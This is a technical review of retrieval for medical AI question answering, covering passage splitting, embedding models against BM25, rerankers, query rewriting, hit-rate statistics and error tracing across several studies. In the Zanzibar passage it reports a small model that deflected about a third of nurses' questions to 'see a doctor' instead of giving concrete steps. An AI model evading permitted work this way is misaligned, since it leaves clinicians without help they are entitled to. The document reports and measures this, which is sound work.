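At the Mayo Clinic, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues built four versions of a system that answered 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. The versions differed in how they split a reference text compiled from surgical textbooks. One, the adaptive version, added sentences to a passage until it reached about 500 words or the next sentence's cosine similarity to the preceding text fell below about 0.8. It also gave each passage a short computer-written title. Two doctors rated the answers.

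| Splitting method | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate | Precision | Share of relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum length | 4 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Sentences grouped by topic | 9 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Separate factual statements | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The article's abstract reports accuracy as 87% with adaptive splitting and 50% with fixed splitting, but these figures include partly accurate answers. Only 50% of answers were fully accurate with adaptive splitting, and 13% with fixed splitting. Adaptive splitting was the only method rated significantly more accurate than fixed splitting. Its advantage may not come entirely from better split points. Its passages could be about three times as long as the fixed ones, so the language model may have received more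 text, and the titles may also have helped.

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, found almost the opposite. Splitting explained just 0.2% of the variation in the benchmark's search scores. But the documents were short, with medians of about 400 tokens (words or parts of words). Any passage from the right document also counted as a hit, so the test could not detect when splitting had separated a recommendation from its exception. The reported passage counts are also puzzling, because notes averaging 421 tokens should fit whole into passages of 512 tokens, yet the article lists 987 such passages for 500 notes.

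Splitting documents into passages has a large effect when they are longer than an embedding model can process. Lee and colleagues tested this with BGE-large, a general embedding model, on their collection of unusual cases. When they cut off both reports and questions after 512 tokens, the search placed the right report in the top ten for 66.0% of questions. Splitting the reports into passages instead raised this to 86.7%, and also splitting long questions raised it to 87.5%.

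Splitting documents at section and sentence boundaries may also help. In preliminary tests for *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, retrieval from textbooks cut at fixed lengths did about as well as no retrieval. The researchers then kept each passage within one section and ended it with a complete sentence. They give no figures for the preliminary tests.

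These results are compatible because splitting short documents has little effect on which document the search finds, but can still determine whether the language model receives the complete advice. A test that scores whole documents will not show whether the model received all of it.

### The benchmark of May 2026

Mikkelsen compared ten embedding models, two variants of them with different settings, and BM25 on three collections of 500 documents each: dictated notes from 40 specialties (MTSamples), published case reports (PMC-Patients) and synthetic notes written by a language model. For each document, a program produced one query of three to six keywords and one natural-language query, usually the document's first one or two sentences. Only the document a query came from counted as correct.

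The 12 embedding configurations searched all three collections with both kinds of query, with documents left whole, split into sections, or split into passages of 512 or 256 tokens. That makes 12 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 conditions. BM25 searched only whole documents, which added six conditions for a total of 294. The main score was MRR over the top ten results.

An analysis of variance split the variation in the 288 embedding scores among the factors. Each factor's share is its sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares.

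| Factor | Share of variance in MRR |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | 40.8% |
| Collection | 24.6% |
| Query format | 19.2% |
| Combination of collection and query format | 5.2% |
| Combination of model and collection | 4.0% |
| Combination of model and query format | 2.9% |
| Splitting | 0.2% |

The remaining 3% or so was mostly unexplained. These shares depend on which models were tested. With keyword queries on the dictated notes, four embedding configurations had an MRR below 0.20, and including such weak candidates inflates the share due to model choice. The four best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, so model choice would have a much smaller effect for a team choosing among them for similar documents.

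The combination of model and collection accounts for a small share overall but includes a striking reversal. The table shows MRR for keyword queries on whole documents.

| Method | Dictated notes | Case reports | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic (general embedding model) | 0.768 | 0.460 | 0.288 |
| BGE-base (general embedding model) | 0.759 | 0.459 | 0.253 |
| BM25 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.266 |
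| MedCPT (trained for medical search) | 0.624 | 0.569 | 0.212 |
| BioLORD (trained for medical similarity) | 0.581 | 0.225 | 0.162 |
| BioBERT (medical text, no search training) | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.040 |
| ClinicalBERT (medical text, no search training) | 0.129 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

Nomic scored highest on dictated notes and BM25 scored highest by a wide margin on case reports, so a team that tested only one document type would have based its choice on that type. This difference depended on the query format. With natural-language queries, Nomic and BM25 scored almost the same on dictated notes (0.889 and 0.883) and were close on case reports (0.950 and 0.999). Natural-language queries also raised BioLORD's score on case reports from 0.225 to 0.884, a larger change than most teams could get by switching models.

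These scores are high partly because of how the program made the queries. Copying a document's opening sentence gives BM25 the exact rare words it needs. To reduce this advantage, Mikkelsen had GPT-4o extract facts such as the diagnosis from 100 documents per collection, then write new queries from those facts alone. The ranking of the methods stayed broadly similar, and BM25 still scored 0.980 on case reports with natural-language queries. Its keyword score on the synthetic notes rose from 0.266 to 0.856. Mikkelsen attributes this rise to cleaner keywords, because the original ones included standard phrases found in many notes. The task was also easier if the search covered only the 100 sampled documents.

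Each collection in the benchmark was also far smaller than a hospital's archive, none contained real hospital records, and clinicians wrote none of the queries. Mikkelsen did not test hybrid search, rerankers or newer embedding models, or measure how search quality affected answers. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often any of them will succeed in a clinic.

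### Medical names and doubtful settings

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT did badly in all three collections, as they had in Mikkelsen's other comparison. Their embeddings were again crowded together, with an average similarity above 0.90 between random documents.

In *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on 12 other retrieval tests. They scored models with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards placing relevant documents near the top. The version of ClinicalBERT that Mikkelsen used averaged 0.06, while GTE-base, a general model trained for search, averaged 0.41. Training GTE-base further on about two million pairs of medical texts raised its average to 0.45, so medical training can help a model that already searches well.

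A general model also did better in a small check in anesthesiology. In Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, embedding models had to find the one matching explanation among ten for each of ten questions. A version of BioBERT ranked the right explanation first for four questions, and GTE-Qwen2, a much larger general model, did so for nine. The researchers had chosen these questions because language models kept answering them wrongly, so the scores do not show how well either embedding model would do on ordinary questions.

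The result for E5-Mistral, the largest model in Mikkelsen's benchmark, needs more caution. With the developer's recommended settings, it had an MRR of 0.062 on the dictated notes, the lowest score in that collection. The score rose to 0.344 when Mikkelsen averaged the vectors for all tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. Mikkelsen suggests that the recommended method does not suit clinical text, but a fault in how the software ran the model could produce the same pattern. The benchmark does not distinguish between these explanations, so the result is weak evidence against the model itself. A team that gets such a low score from a well-regarded model should first check the model's settings on a few easy queries.

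### Training an embedding model on hospital records

If no available model searches local documents well, a hospital can fine-tune one, which means training it further. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues did this at University Hospital Essen with 400,000 German documents, split equally among radiology reports, discharge letters, pathology reports and operation notes (*Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, 2026).

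The researchers split the documents into about 3.2 million passages of at most 450 characters. For each passage, a language model running inside the hospital's network wrote five questions with answers. After automatic filtering, about 11 million question-answer pairs remained. They used 8.8 million of these to fine-tune a multilingual embedding model, E5-large, through contrastive learning on the questions and passages. They tested it on the remaining pairs, all from other patients. One training run took about eight days on a single graphics processor.

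The retrieval test used mean average precision (mAP), which resembles MRR but counts every correct passage. If the correct passages rank first and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. In a search of 173,933 passages from 26,358 patients, fine-tuning raised mAP over the top 100 from 0.14 to 0.27. A version trained on records in which names and other identifying details had been replaced scored 0.25. The hospital has published that version for others to use.

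The low absolute scores partly reflect an odd definition of a correct passage. Arzideh and colleagues looked for questions that the language model had written more than once, and counted every passage that had produced the same question as correct. This favors generic questions such as "What is the diagnosis?" A passage that answered a question could also count as wrong if the language model had worded the question it wrote from that passage differently.

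The answers improved much less. Arzideh and colleagues scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. When the system could retrieve passages from any patient, the score rose from 0.533 to 0.563. When it searched only the relevant patient's records, as a doctor would normally want, the score rose from 0.608 to 0.611. They did not test whether the second difference was statistically significant. Each patient typically had fewer than 30 passages, so the original model already retrieved most of the relevant ones.

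Such scores are also a poor measure of safety. Arzideh and colleagues point out that an answer can confuse left with right, or drop a "no," and still closely resemble the reference. They did not test whether the system declined to answer when the passages were inadequate.

A physician checked 200 training pairs and found problems in 48 (24%). In 36 pairs the passage could not answer the question, and 12 had factual or medical mistakes. The same language model wrote the training and test questions, which may have favored the fine-tuned model. For searching one patient's records, filtering by patient identity is a better first step than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes more sense for searching across a whole hospital, but the study did not compare it with BM25 or a reranker, either of which would be easier to try.

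### How BM25 scores a passage

BM25 adds up points for the words that a question q and a passage p share:

score(q, p) = sum over question words of w × f × (k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/M)]

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and M is the average passage length. The weight w is larger for rare words. In a common version, if n of N passages contain the word, then

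w = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Suppose 5 of the 490 passages from the carotid guideline contain "restenosis," a renewed narrowing after treatment, and 245 contain "patient." Their weights are 4.49 and 0.69, so matching "restenosis" counts about 6.5 times as much as matching "patient."

The setting k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises a passage's score, and b controls the penalty for long passages. Mikkelsen used k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. With these values, in a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. In a passage twice the average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 0.69. Across 16 combinations of these settings, the MRR changed by at most 0.038, so BM25 needs little tuning.

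BM25 is good at finding exact terms such as drug names, gene names and local abbreviations. It also takes little compute, and a developer can see which words produced each score. Its main weakness is that it does not match synonyms.

### Hybrid search, rerankers and query rewriting

Hybrid search runs BM25 and dense retrieval together to find passages that one of them would miss. Adding their raw scores would be misleading because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, while BM25 has no fixed upper limit. Many systems use reciprocal rank fusion instead, which ignores the scores and adds up

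1 / (c + rank)

for each list in which the passage appears, where c is often 60. A passage that ranks fifth in one list and sixth in the other gets 1/65 + 1/66 = 0.031. A passage that ranks first in one list and fortieth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.026. The first passage therefore ends up higher, which is a problem if the second has the answer and only one method recognized it. Hybrid search helps most when the two methods make different mistakes and neither is very poor. It also requires two indexes and two searches.

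A reranker can correct finer errors, such as ranking advice for patients without symptoms above advice for those with symptoms. The system in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* retrieves up to 150 candidates and keeps the six that the reranker scores highest. A reranker cannot recover a passage that is missing from the candidates, so the final hit rate cannot exceed the hit rate at 150. The reranker also has to process every candidate again for each new question.

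Query rewriting addresses differences in wording between questions and documents. In the same study, a language model turned a long story about a boy whose asthma worsens in spring into the query "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator." The new query uses textbook terms, but it also contains the model's guess about the answer. If the guess is wrong, the search may find convincing evidence about the wrong mechanism. The prompt also told the model to remove patient details that do not appear in textbooks. For the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery, the model could drop the fact that the episode was five days ago. The researchers reduced this risk by searching with both the original question and the new one.

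They tested these additions on 1,273 licensing-style questions from MedQA, using a small medical language model with eight billion parameters.

| Search | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | Not given | 0.07 |
| Dense retrieval | 59.1% | 56.4–61.8% | 0.30 |
| Dense, with rewriting | 60.0% | 57.3–62.7% | 0.60 |
| Dense, with rewriting and a reranker | 60.5% | 57.8–63.2% | 0.66 |
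| Hybrid, with rewriting and a reranker | 59.3% | 56.6–62.0% | 2.42 |

Rewriting added about 12 correct answers and the reranker added about six more, while switching to hybrid search reduced them by about 15. All four intervals overlap heavily, so these differences may be due to chance. Hybrid search was also slow, but this may be due to the software used, since keyword search is normally fast. Hybrid search may still have found more of the right passages, because the test measured correct answers and not retrieval.

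Other medical evidence on these additions is mixed. Sahoo and colleagues found that combining BM25 with dense retrieval improved the search for contradicting papers but worsened the search for supporting ones. The reranker tested by Amirshahi and colleagues favored planted false documents. Each addition should therefore be adopted only if tests on local questions show that it improves results.

### Collecting questions and marking the evidence

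A local test needs questions that clinicians have asked, with their abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing details. It is quicker to have a language model write questions from the passages, as *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes for 10,195 passages from 300 NICE guidelines. But such questions tend to reuse the passage's wording and always have an answer in the collection. They can also be unrealistic. When Arzideh and colleagues asked two physicians and two students to remove generated questions that were unsuitable or had wrong answers, each removed between 27% and 51%.

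A better approach is to collect de-identified questions for several weeks across different shifts and professions. If the system will serve both a neurology ward and an emergency department, both should contribute questions. The developer should keep questions that the document collection can't answer, but report them separately from the hit rate, because no search method could succeed on them.

For each remaining question, clinicians should mark the exact text needed for a safe answer, including exceptions. They should mark it in the original document so that the marks still apply if the developer changes how the document is split into passages. For the nose-surgery question, they would mark both the instruction to rinse and the warning about bleeding, and a search should count as a full hit only if the top k passages contain both. Two clinicians should mark a sample of the questions independently,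 since disagreement may reveal that a question is ambiguous. Clinicians should also review unmarked passages that any method ranks highly, in case the same advice appears elsewhere.

All methods should then search the same collection with the same questions. Every comparison should include BM25 as a baseline, since it needs little computing power, alongside two or three embedding models trained for search. The developer should change one part at a time and have each method return a similar total amount of text. Five passages of 500 words can easily contain more of the needed evidence than five passages of 150 words, even if the search is no better.

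### How certain is the hit rate?

Suppose a method finds the needed text for 160 of 200 questions, a hit rate of 80%. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

or about 74% to 86%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%, gives 74% to 85%. To halve the margin, the developer would need about four times as many questions. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If many are versions of the same question, the true uncertainty is greater.

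Small tests are common in published work, and they can be misleading. *RAGMed* (2025) compares two embedding models on 18 queries. At a hit rate of 80%, the margin of error for 18 questions would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues tested 46 questions, a system using a medical embedding model answered 33 correctly, compared with 30 for a general model under the same settings, but on 350 questions the general model produced the best result.

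When two methods answer the same questions, comparing their separate intervals ignores how they did on each question. Suppose a second method finds the needed text for 170 of the 200 questions. Its interval, about 80% to 90%, overlaps the first method's, but the evidence for a real difference comes from the questions on which only one method succeeds. If the first method alone succeeds on five questions and the second alone on 15, equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 25 and 35, the difference would still be ten questions, but equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 25% of the time.

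The anesthesiology check can be analyzed the same way. GTE-Qwen2 found the right explanation for five questions that BioBERT missed, and BioBERT found none that GTE-Qwen2 missed. If the models were equally good, a split of five to zero in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This is some evidence that GTE-Qwen2 is better, but not enough for a hospital to choose a model on that basis.

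When a developer tries many retrieval methods, the best one's score will usually be partly luck. The developer should set aside some questions at the start, choose a method using the rest, and report the hit rate on the questions set aside.

### Learning from the misses

Clinicians and developers should read every miss together, because the hit rate does not show what kind of text a search misses. The pattern of misses suggests what to try first.

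| What the miss looks like | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| No document contains the answer | Add a source document |
| The exception is in the neighboring passage | Change the splitting, or supply the surrounding text |
| An exact drug name matches, but dense retrieval ranks the passage low | Hybrid search |
| The question uses an abbreviation that the document spells out | Query rewriting, or a checked list of abbreviations |
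| The right passage ranks 20th and k is 5 | A reranker |
| Advice for the wrong patient group ranks first | Labels and filters, or a reranker |

After each fix, the developer should rerun all the questions, because a change that corrects one miss can cause others. Clinicians should also record how much harm each miss could do. A search with an 80% hit rate that mostly misses background information may be safer than one with an 85% hit rate that misses contraindications.

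## Finding out which stage caused a wrong answer

A missed passage doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the language model may be able to answer without it, and a successful search doesn't guarantee a right answer. Developers therefore need to trace wrong answers as well as missed passages, but the wording of an answer rarely reveals its cause. Suppose the doctor of the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery asks a medical AI about surgery and gets the answer that it "should be considered," which is the weaker recommendation for patients without symptoms. The search may have returned only that recommendation, or it may have returned both and the model used the wrong one. A better embedding model might fix the search error, but it wouldn't keep the model from using the wrong recommendation when it has both.

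### Four questions to ask in order

Tracing an error requires records. For every answer, the system should save the question, any rewritten query, a ranked list of passages that extends well past the top-k, the exact prompt and the answer. A reviewer can then ask:

1. Was the needed passage in the collection? Repeating the same search can't settle this, because it may miss the passage again. The reviewer should look through the documents by hand or combine the results of several search methods.
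2. Did the search retrieve it? The reviewer should read the prompt itself, since a retrieved table may have arrived as a jumble of numbers.
3. Did the model use it? The citations offer a clue, although a model can draw on a passage without citing it.
4. Did the answer follow from it? A model can cite the right recommendation and still drop its time limit.

For the 74-year-old, the records might show that the passage with the right recommendation ranked seventh when k was 5. In that case, the passage was in the collection but not in the prompt, so the error began in the ranking.

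Reviewers usually assign each error to the first stage that failed, which overstates how many errors better search would prevent. Suppose the search misses the needed passage for 25 of 100 questions, every miss leads to a wrong answer, and the model misreads 20% of the passages it receives. The system then makes 25 search errors and 15 reading errors. A perfect search would remove only 20 of these 40 errors, because the model would misread five of the 25 newly found passages.

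### Supplying the right passage by hand

The reviewer can check the diagnosis by changing the passages in the prompt and asking the question again. Each version needs several runs.

| Passages in the prompt | If the answer is now right | If the answer is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct passage alone | The search missed it, or other passages distracted the model | The model misread it, or the question was unclear |
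| The correct passage added to those first retrieved | The search had missed it | The model may have chosen badly among the passages |
| None | The retrieved passages misled the model | The model doesn't know the answer either |

In the oral cancer study by Vollmer and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 4.96 out of 5 when the correct section was supplied by hand, so it lost only 0.04 points in writing the answer. With search results instead, it lost another 0.52 points because passages were missing, incomplete or distracting. The study tested only one model this way, and another might lose more in the writing.

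### German stroke guidelines: mostly search errors

Vach and colleagues traced the errors of the system described at the start, which searches German guidelines on carotid narrowing and acute stroke. Two radiologists wrote 85 questions about these guidelines. For each question, the system used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to pick five of 770 passages, and four language models answered from the same five. Two specialists graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

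| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong | Wrong because of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without retrieval | 17 | 40 | 28 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 48 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 16 | 9 | 8 |

One member of the team then examined the 50 wrong answers from the systems with retrieval and attributed 40 of them (80%) to retrieval. In some cases, the search had confused endarterectomy with stenting. In others, the passages contained unreadable tables, or the relevant information was scattered across the guideline. Another eight were reasoning errors by the model, such as misreading the age limits for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve pressure after a large stroke. The last two came from vague questions, including one about when "dual platelet inhibition"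 was advisable that gave no clinical situation.

The 80% figure has limitations. Because all four models received the same passages, one failed search could produce up to four wrong answers, and the 40 cases could come from as few as 11 questions. The analysis also left out the 78 inaccurate answers, which may have had different causes. The "retrieval" category also includes faults that need different repairs. For example, a better embedding model might distinguish surgery from stenting, but it can't restore a table that the software garbled before indexing.

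A high share of retrieval errors like this can also make retrieval look worse than it was. GPT-4o-mini gave 28 wrong answers without retrieval and 13 with it, even though ten of those 13 were retrieval errors. The same pattern appears in *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*, which concerns tumors with faulty DNA repair. Missing knowledge caused most of the errors without retrieval. Adding retrieval made that cause less common, and failed searches often accounted for more than half of the errors that remained.

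Vach and colleagues next compared five search methods. They had a language model write one question for each of 384 passages, then counted how often each method returned the original passage in its top five results.

| Search method | Original passage in the top five | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.0% | 77.9–85.5% |
| bge-m3 | 78.4% | 74.0–82.2% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 74.7% | 70.2–78.8% |
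| text-embedding-3-small | 70.1% | 65.3–74.4% |
| distiluse-base-multilingual | 34.1% | 29.6–39.0% |

BM25's lead was not statistically significant over either bge-m3, the best embedding model, or the model the system used. Questions written from a passage also tend to repeat its words, which favors a keyword search. Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models may handle specialist German terms poorly. They didn't rerun the 85 clinical questions with BM25, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers it would have corrected.

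### The Yale-led evaluation: search and selection both fail

Kim and colleagues, a Yale-led team, examined each stage in much more detail. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about answers to 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The search used MedCPT, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches, and covered PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, guidelines and a set of teaching articles. It gave the models 16 passages per question.

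The judgments were based on a list of "must-have" statements for each question, the facts a complete answer needs. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements.

| Search result | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
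| Must-have statements supported by the top 16 | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results on exam-style questions to how much detail the questions contain. A case that mentions a patient's age, medical history, drugs and laboratory results gives the embedding model many topics to match besides the one that matters.

The models then made further errors when choosing which passages to cite. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 and 1.6. These choices were still better than random, since 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, compared with 22% of those it received. Some of the "irrelevant" passages may have supported correct details that were not on the must-have list. When GPT-4o cited irrelevant passages, 95.2% of its statements were true, close to the 97.1% when it cited relevant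 ones. For Llama, the figures were 85.5% and 93.8%.

The final answers got slightly worse overall with retrieval. The share without any false statement fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop amounts to only 12 answers, which chance might explain. For example, if its results with and without retrieval had differed on 50 questions, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 19 would occur about 12% of the time even if both versions were equally good. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were true.

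Following each must-have statement through the stages gives the clearest evidence of what caused a wrong answer. The table shows how often answers included these statements with and without retrieval.

| Support for the statement | GPT-4o without | GPT-4o with | Llama without | Llama with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
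| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found support for a statement and the model cited it. When the search found no support, the models left out facts they had included without retrieval, perhaps because they followed the other passages instead. The search found no support for about two-thirds of the must-have statements, so small losses on those outweighed the gains.

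In one case, GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage written for a different context gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit. Asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models described a patient's symptoms without retrieval and the length of the flu season with it. When a patient asked whether poison ivy was contagious, the search returned texts about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film, and Llama described the character. A better search could prevent the poison ivy error, as could leaving general encyclopedia pages out of the collection. The prolactin passage was on the right topic, so the model also needed to detect that the limit didn't apply.

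### What filtering and rewriting repaired

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both stages. They trained Llama on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments and used it to filter out irrelevant passages so that these would not distract the answering model. To improve the search, they had the answering model write a first answer and used it as the new query. On one set of exam questions, the new queries raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

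The next table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions when the search retrieved 32 passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With filtering and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

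The abstract highlights the gain of 12 points on MedMCQA, but ordinary retrieval had already supplied 9.2 of them at this setting. The repairs made a bigger difference on MedQA, where they turned a loss into a gain, but they didn't help on MMLU-Pro.

With retrieval, GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, the two hardest sets. It gained nothing on MedQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because each is the best result from six values of k. Among MedCPT, BM25 and a newer embedding model, no retriever was consistently best across the five sets.

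Filters and rewritten queries can cause errors too. The trained filter kept only 66% of the relevant passages, and 41% of what it kept was irrelevant. GPT-4o, used as a filter without training, kept only a third of the relevant passages. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), one person sorted a newer system's errors on MedQA. About 20% arose because a filter dropped a relevant page, and 15% because a rewritten query drifted off topic. The system found no relevant page in 36% and misread a relevant one in the remaining 30%. A developer who adds a filter should therefore save the passages it removes as well as those it keeps.

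### Zanzibar: better search, same answers

In the assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that *MAM-AI* describes, improving the search did almost nothing. The assistant runs entirely on an Android device because internet connections there are unreliable. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives three of those passages to Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for the device. The developer tested it on 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, using an automated judge to measure what share of the key facts in an expert's answer each response contained.

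Replacing the original embedding model, Gecko, with EmbeddingGemma raised the share of useful passages in the top three from 27% to 40% on these cases. The share of key facts in the answers went from 12.5% to 12.6%. Without any retrieval, it was 17.8%.

One possible reason was that the model often avoided answering. In about a third of the cases, it told the nurse to see a doctor instead of explaining what to do first. The developer rewrote the instructions to say that the user was a clinician and needed concrete steps, which cut these evasions to 3%. The answers improved far more than they had with the better search, but the order stayed the same:

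| Search | Key facts, original instructions | Key facts, new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Gecko | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 12.6% | 27.9% |

*MAM-AI* concludes that the main obstacle is how the small model uses the passages. To check whether the collection contained the needed information, the developer combined the top 20 results of seven search methods, and found that it usually did. At least one of these passages was useful for 96.5% of the Kenyan cases, and at least one was complete and specific for 89.4%.

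But the search still often failed to put it in the prompt. Even with EmbeddingGemma, three in five of the passages the model received for these cases were not useful, and their average relevance was 2.13 on a scale of 0 to 6. Two rerankers raised precision sharply on a separate test set but hardly changed it on the Kenyan cases, so they couldn't show what a better search would do. The developer supplied good passages by hand for 2,989 other questions. With the new instructions, Gemma 4 contradicted those passages or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of its answers, about the same rate as a model roughly a hundred times larger. That test measured whether the answers stayed within their sources, not how many key facts they included, so it doesn't show whether perfect passages would have improved the Kenyan answers.

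A pair of nearly identical questions suggests that better passages would sometimes have led to a better answer. One question described a pregnant patient with "severe nausea," and the search found a section on treatment. The answer named several drugs and listed the tests to order. The other question described the same patient as having "hyperemesis gravidarum," the medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The search returned a definition, a student exercise and a general passage that named no drug, and the answer said only that the patient would receive "an antiemetic." The fault lay in the search, and partly in the collection, which included student exercises.

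The test with hand-picked passages also helped in choosing a model. Gemma 3n, an alternative of the same size, included more of the key facts in the Kenyan cases, but it strayed from the supplied passages about twice as often as Gemma 4. With the new instructions, the judge flagged 11 of Gemma 3n's 312 Kenyan answers as dangerous, compared with one of Gemma 4's. One of the 11 gave a penicillin dose for syphilis about a tenth of the correct amount. A second language model judged about ten of Gemma 3n's 11 flags to be genuine and Gemma 4's to be a false alarm, but no clinician has confirmed this.

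Because retrieval sometimes made answers worse, the developer looked for a way to skip it when it was unlikely to help. In a test with Gemma 3n, perfect predictions of when retrieval would help would have raised the share of key facts in the answers from 29.7% to 35.4%, but cosine similarity predicted this no better than chance. The similarity score therefore can't replace a test that runs the same questions with and without passages.

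### Sorting errors automatically

Reviewing answers by hand is slow, so some developers use software to sort them. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether the retrieved passages contain the answer to each question and whether the response adheres to those passages. A language model scores adherence from 0 to 1, and the tool treats 0.7 or more as high. The table shows the results for 59 questions about US preventive care guidelines. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question from three passages.

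| | High adherence | Low adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer retrieved | "Effective use": 29 | "Information blindness": 5 |
| Answer not retrieved | "Lucky guess": 20 | "Correct rejection": 5 |

Changing the instructions or the model might fix information blindness, while improving the search or the collection might fix the cases in the second row. The tool also showed that the top two passages often overlapped. Only four questions had their answer in the second-ranked passage alone, so replacing near-duplicates with different passages might help.

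The labels can mislead, however, because adherence isn't the same as correctness. "Effective use" and "lucky guess" sound like correct answers, and together they cover 49 of the 59 questions. But only 42 answers (71%) were correct, so at least seven of those 49 were wrong. For example, if a medical AI gave the 74-year-old's doctor an accurate summary of the wrong passage, the advice for patients without symptoms, the tool could count it as a lucky guess. A developer should therefore also record whether clinicians judged each answer correct, and split each group accordingly.

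The test for whether the search found the answer can also be wrong. A passage can pass if one of its sentences has a similarity of at least 0.75 to the expected answer, as measured by MiniLM, a small embedding model. Spaanderman and colleagues reported that a MiniLM model gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.80, so the tool could count a passage that states the opposite of the answer as a successful search. Reviewers should check a sample from each group by hand, especially where the answer depends on a "no" or a number.

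### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies seem to blame different stages, but their systems also had very different jobs.

| | German guidelines | Yale-led evaluation | Zanzibar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 770 passages | More than 50 million texts | 63,650 passages |
| Questions | Details of two guidelines | Patient questions and exam-style cases | Nurse-written cases |
| Passages supplied | 5 | 16 | 3 |
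| Without retrieval | 20% correct (GPT-4o-mini) | 68% fully factual (GPT-4o) | 32.8% of key facts |
| With retrieval | 57.6% | 62% | 27.9% |

A large collection contains more passages that resemble the right one, and a broad one contains more on unrelated subjects, so the retriever has more wrong passages it could return. The number of passages supplied may also matter, but the best number depends on the model. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that, on a sample of multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B got steadily worse with more than three passages, while Llama 3.1-70B did best with 25 or more.

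The type of question determines how much the model needs the passages. The German questions were about particular guidelines that GPT-4o-mini had poor recall of. Many questions in the Yale-led evaluation were about general medical knowledge, and GPT-4o could answer them without the passages.

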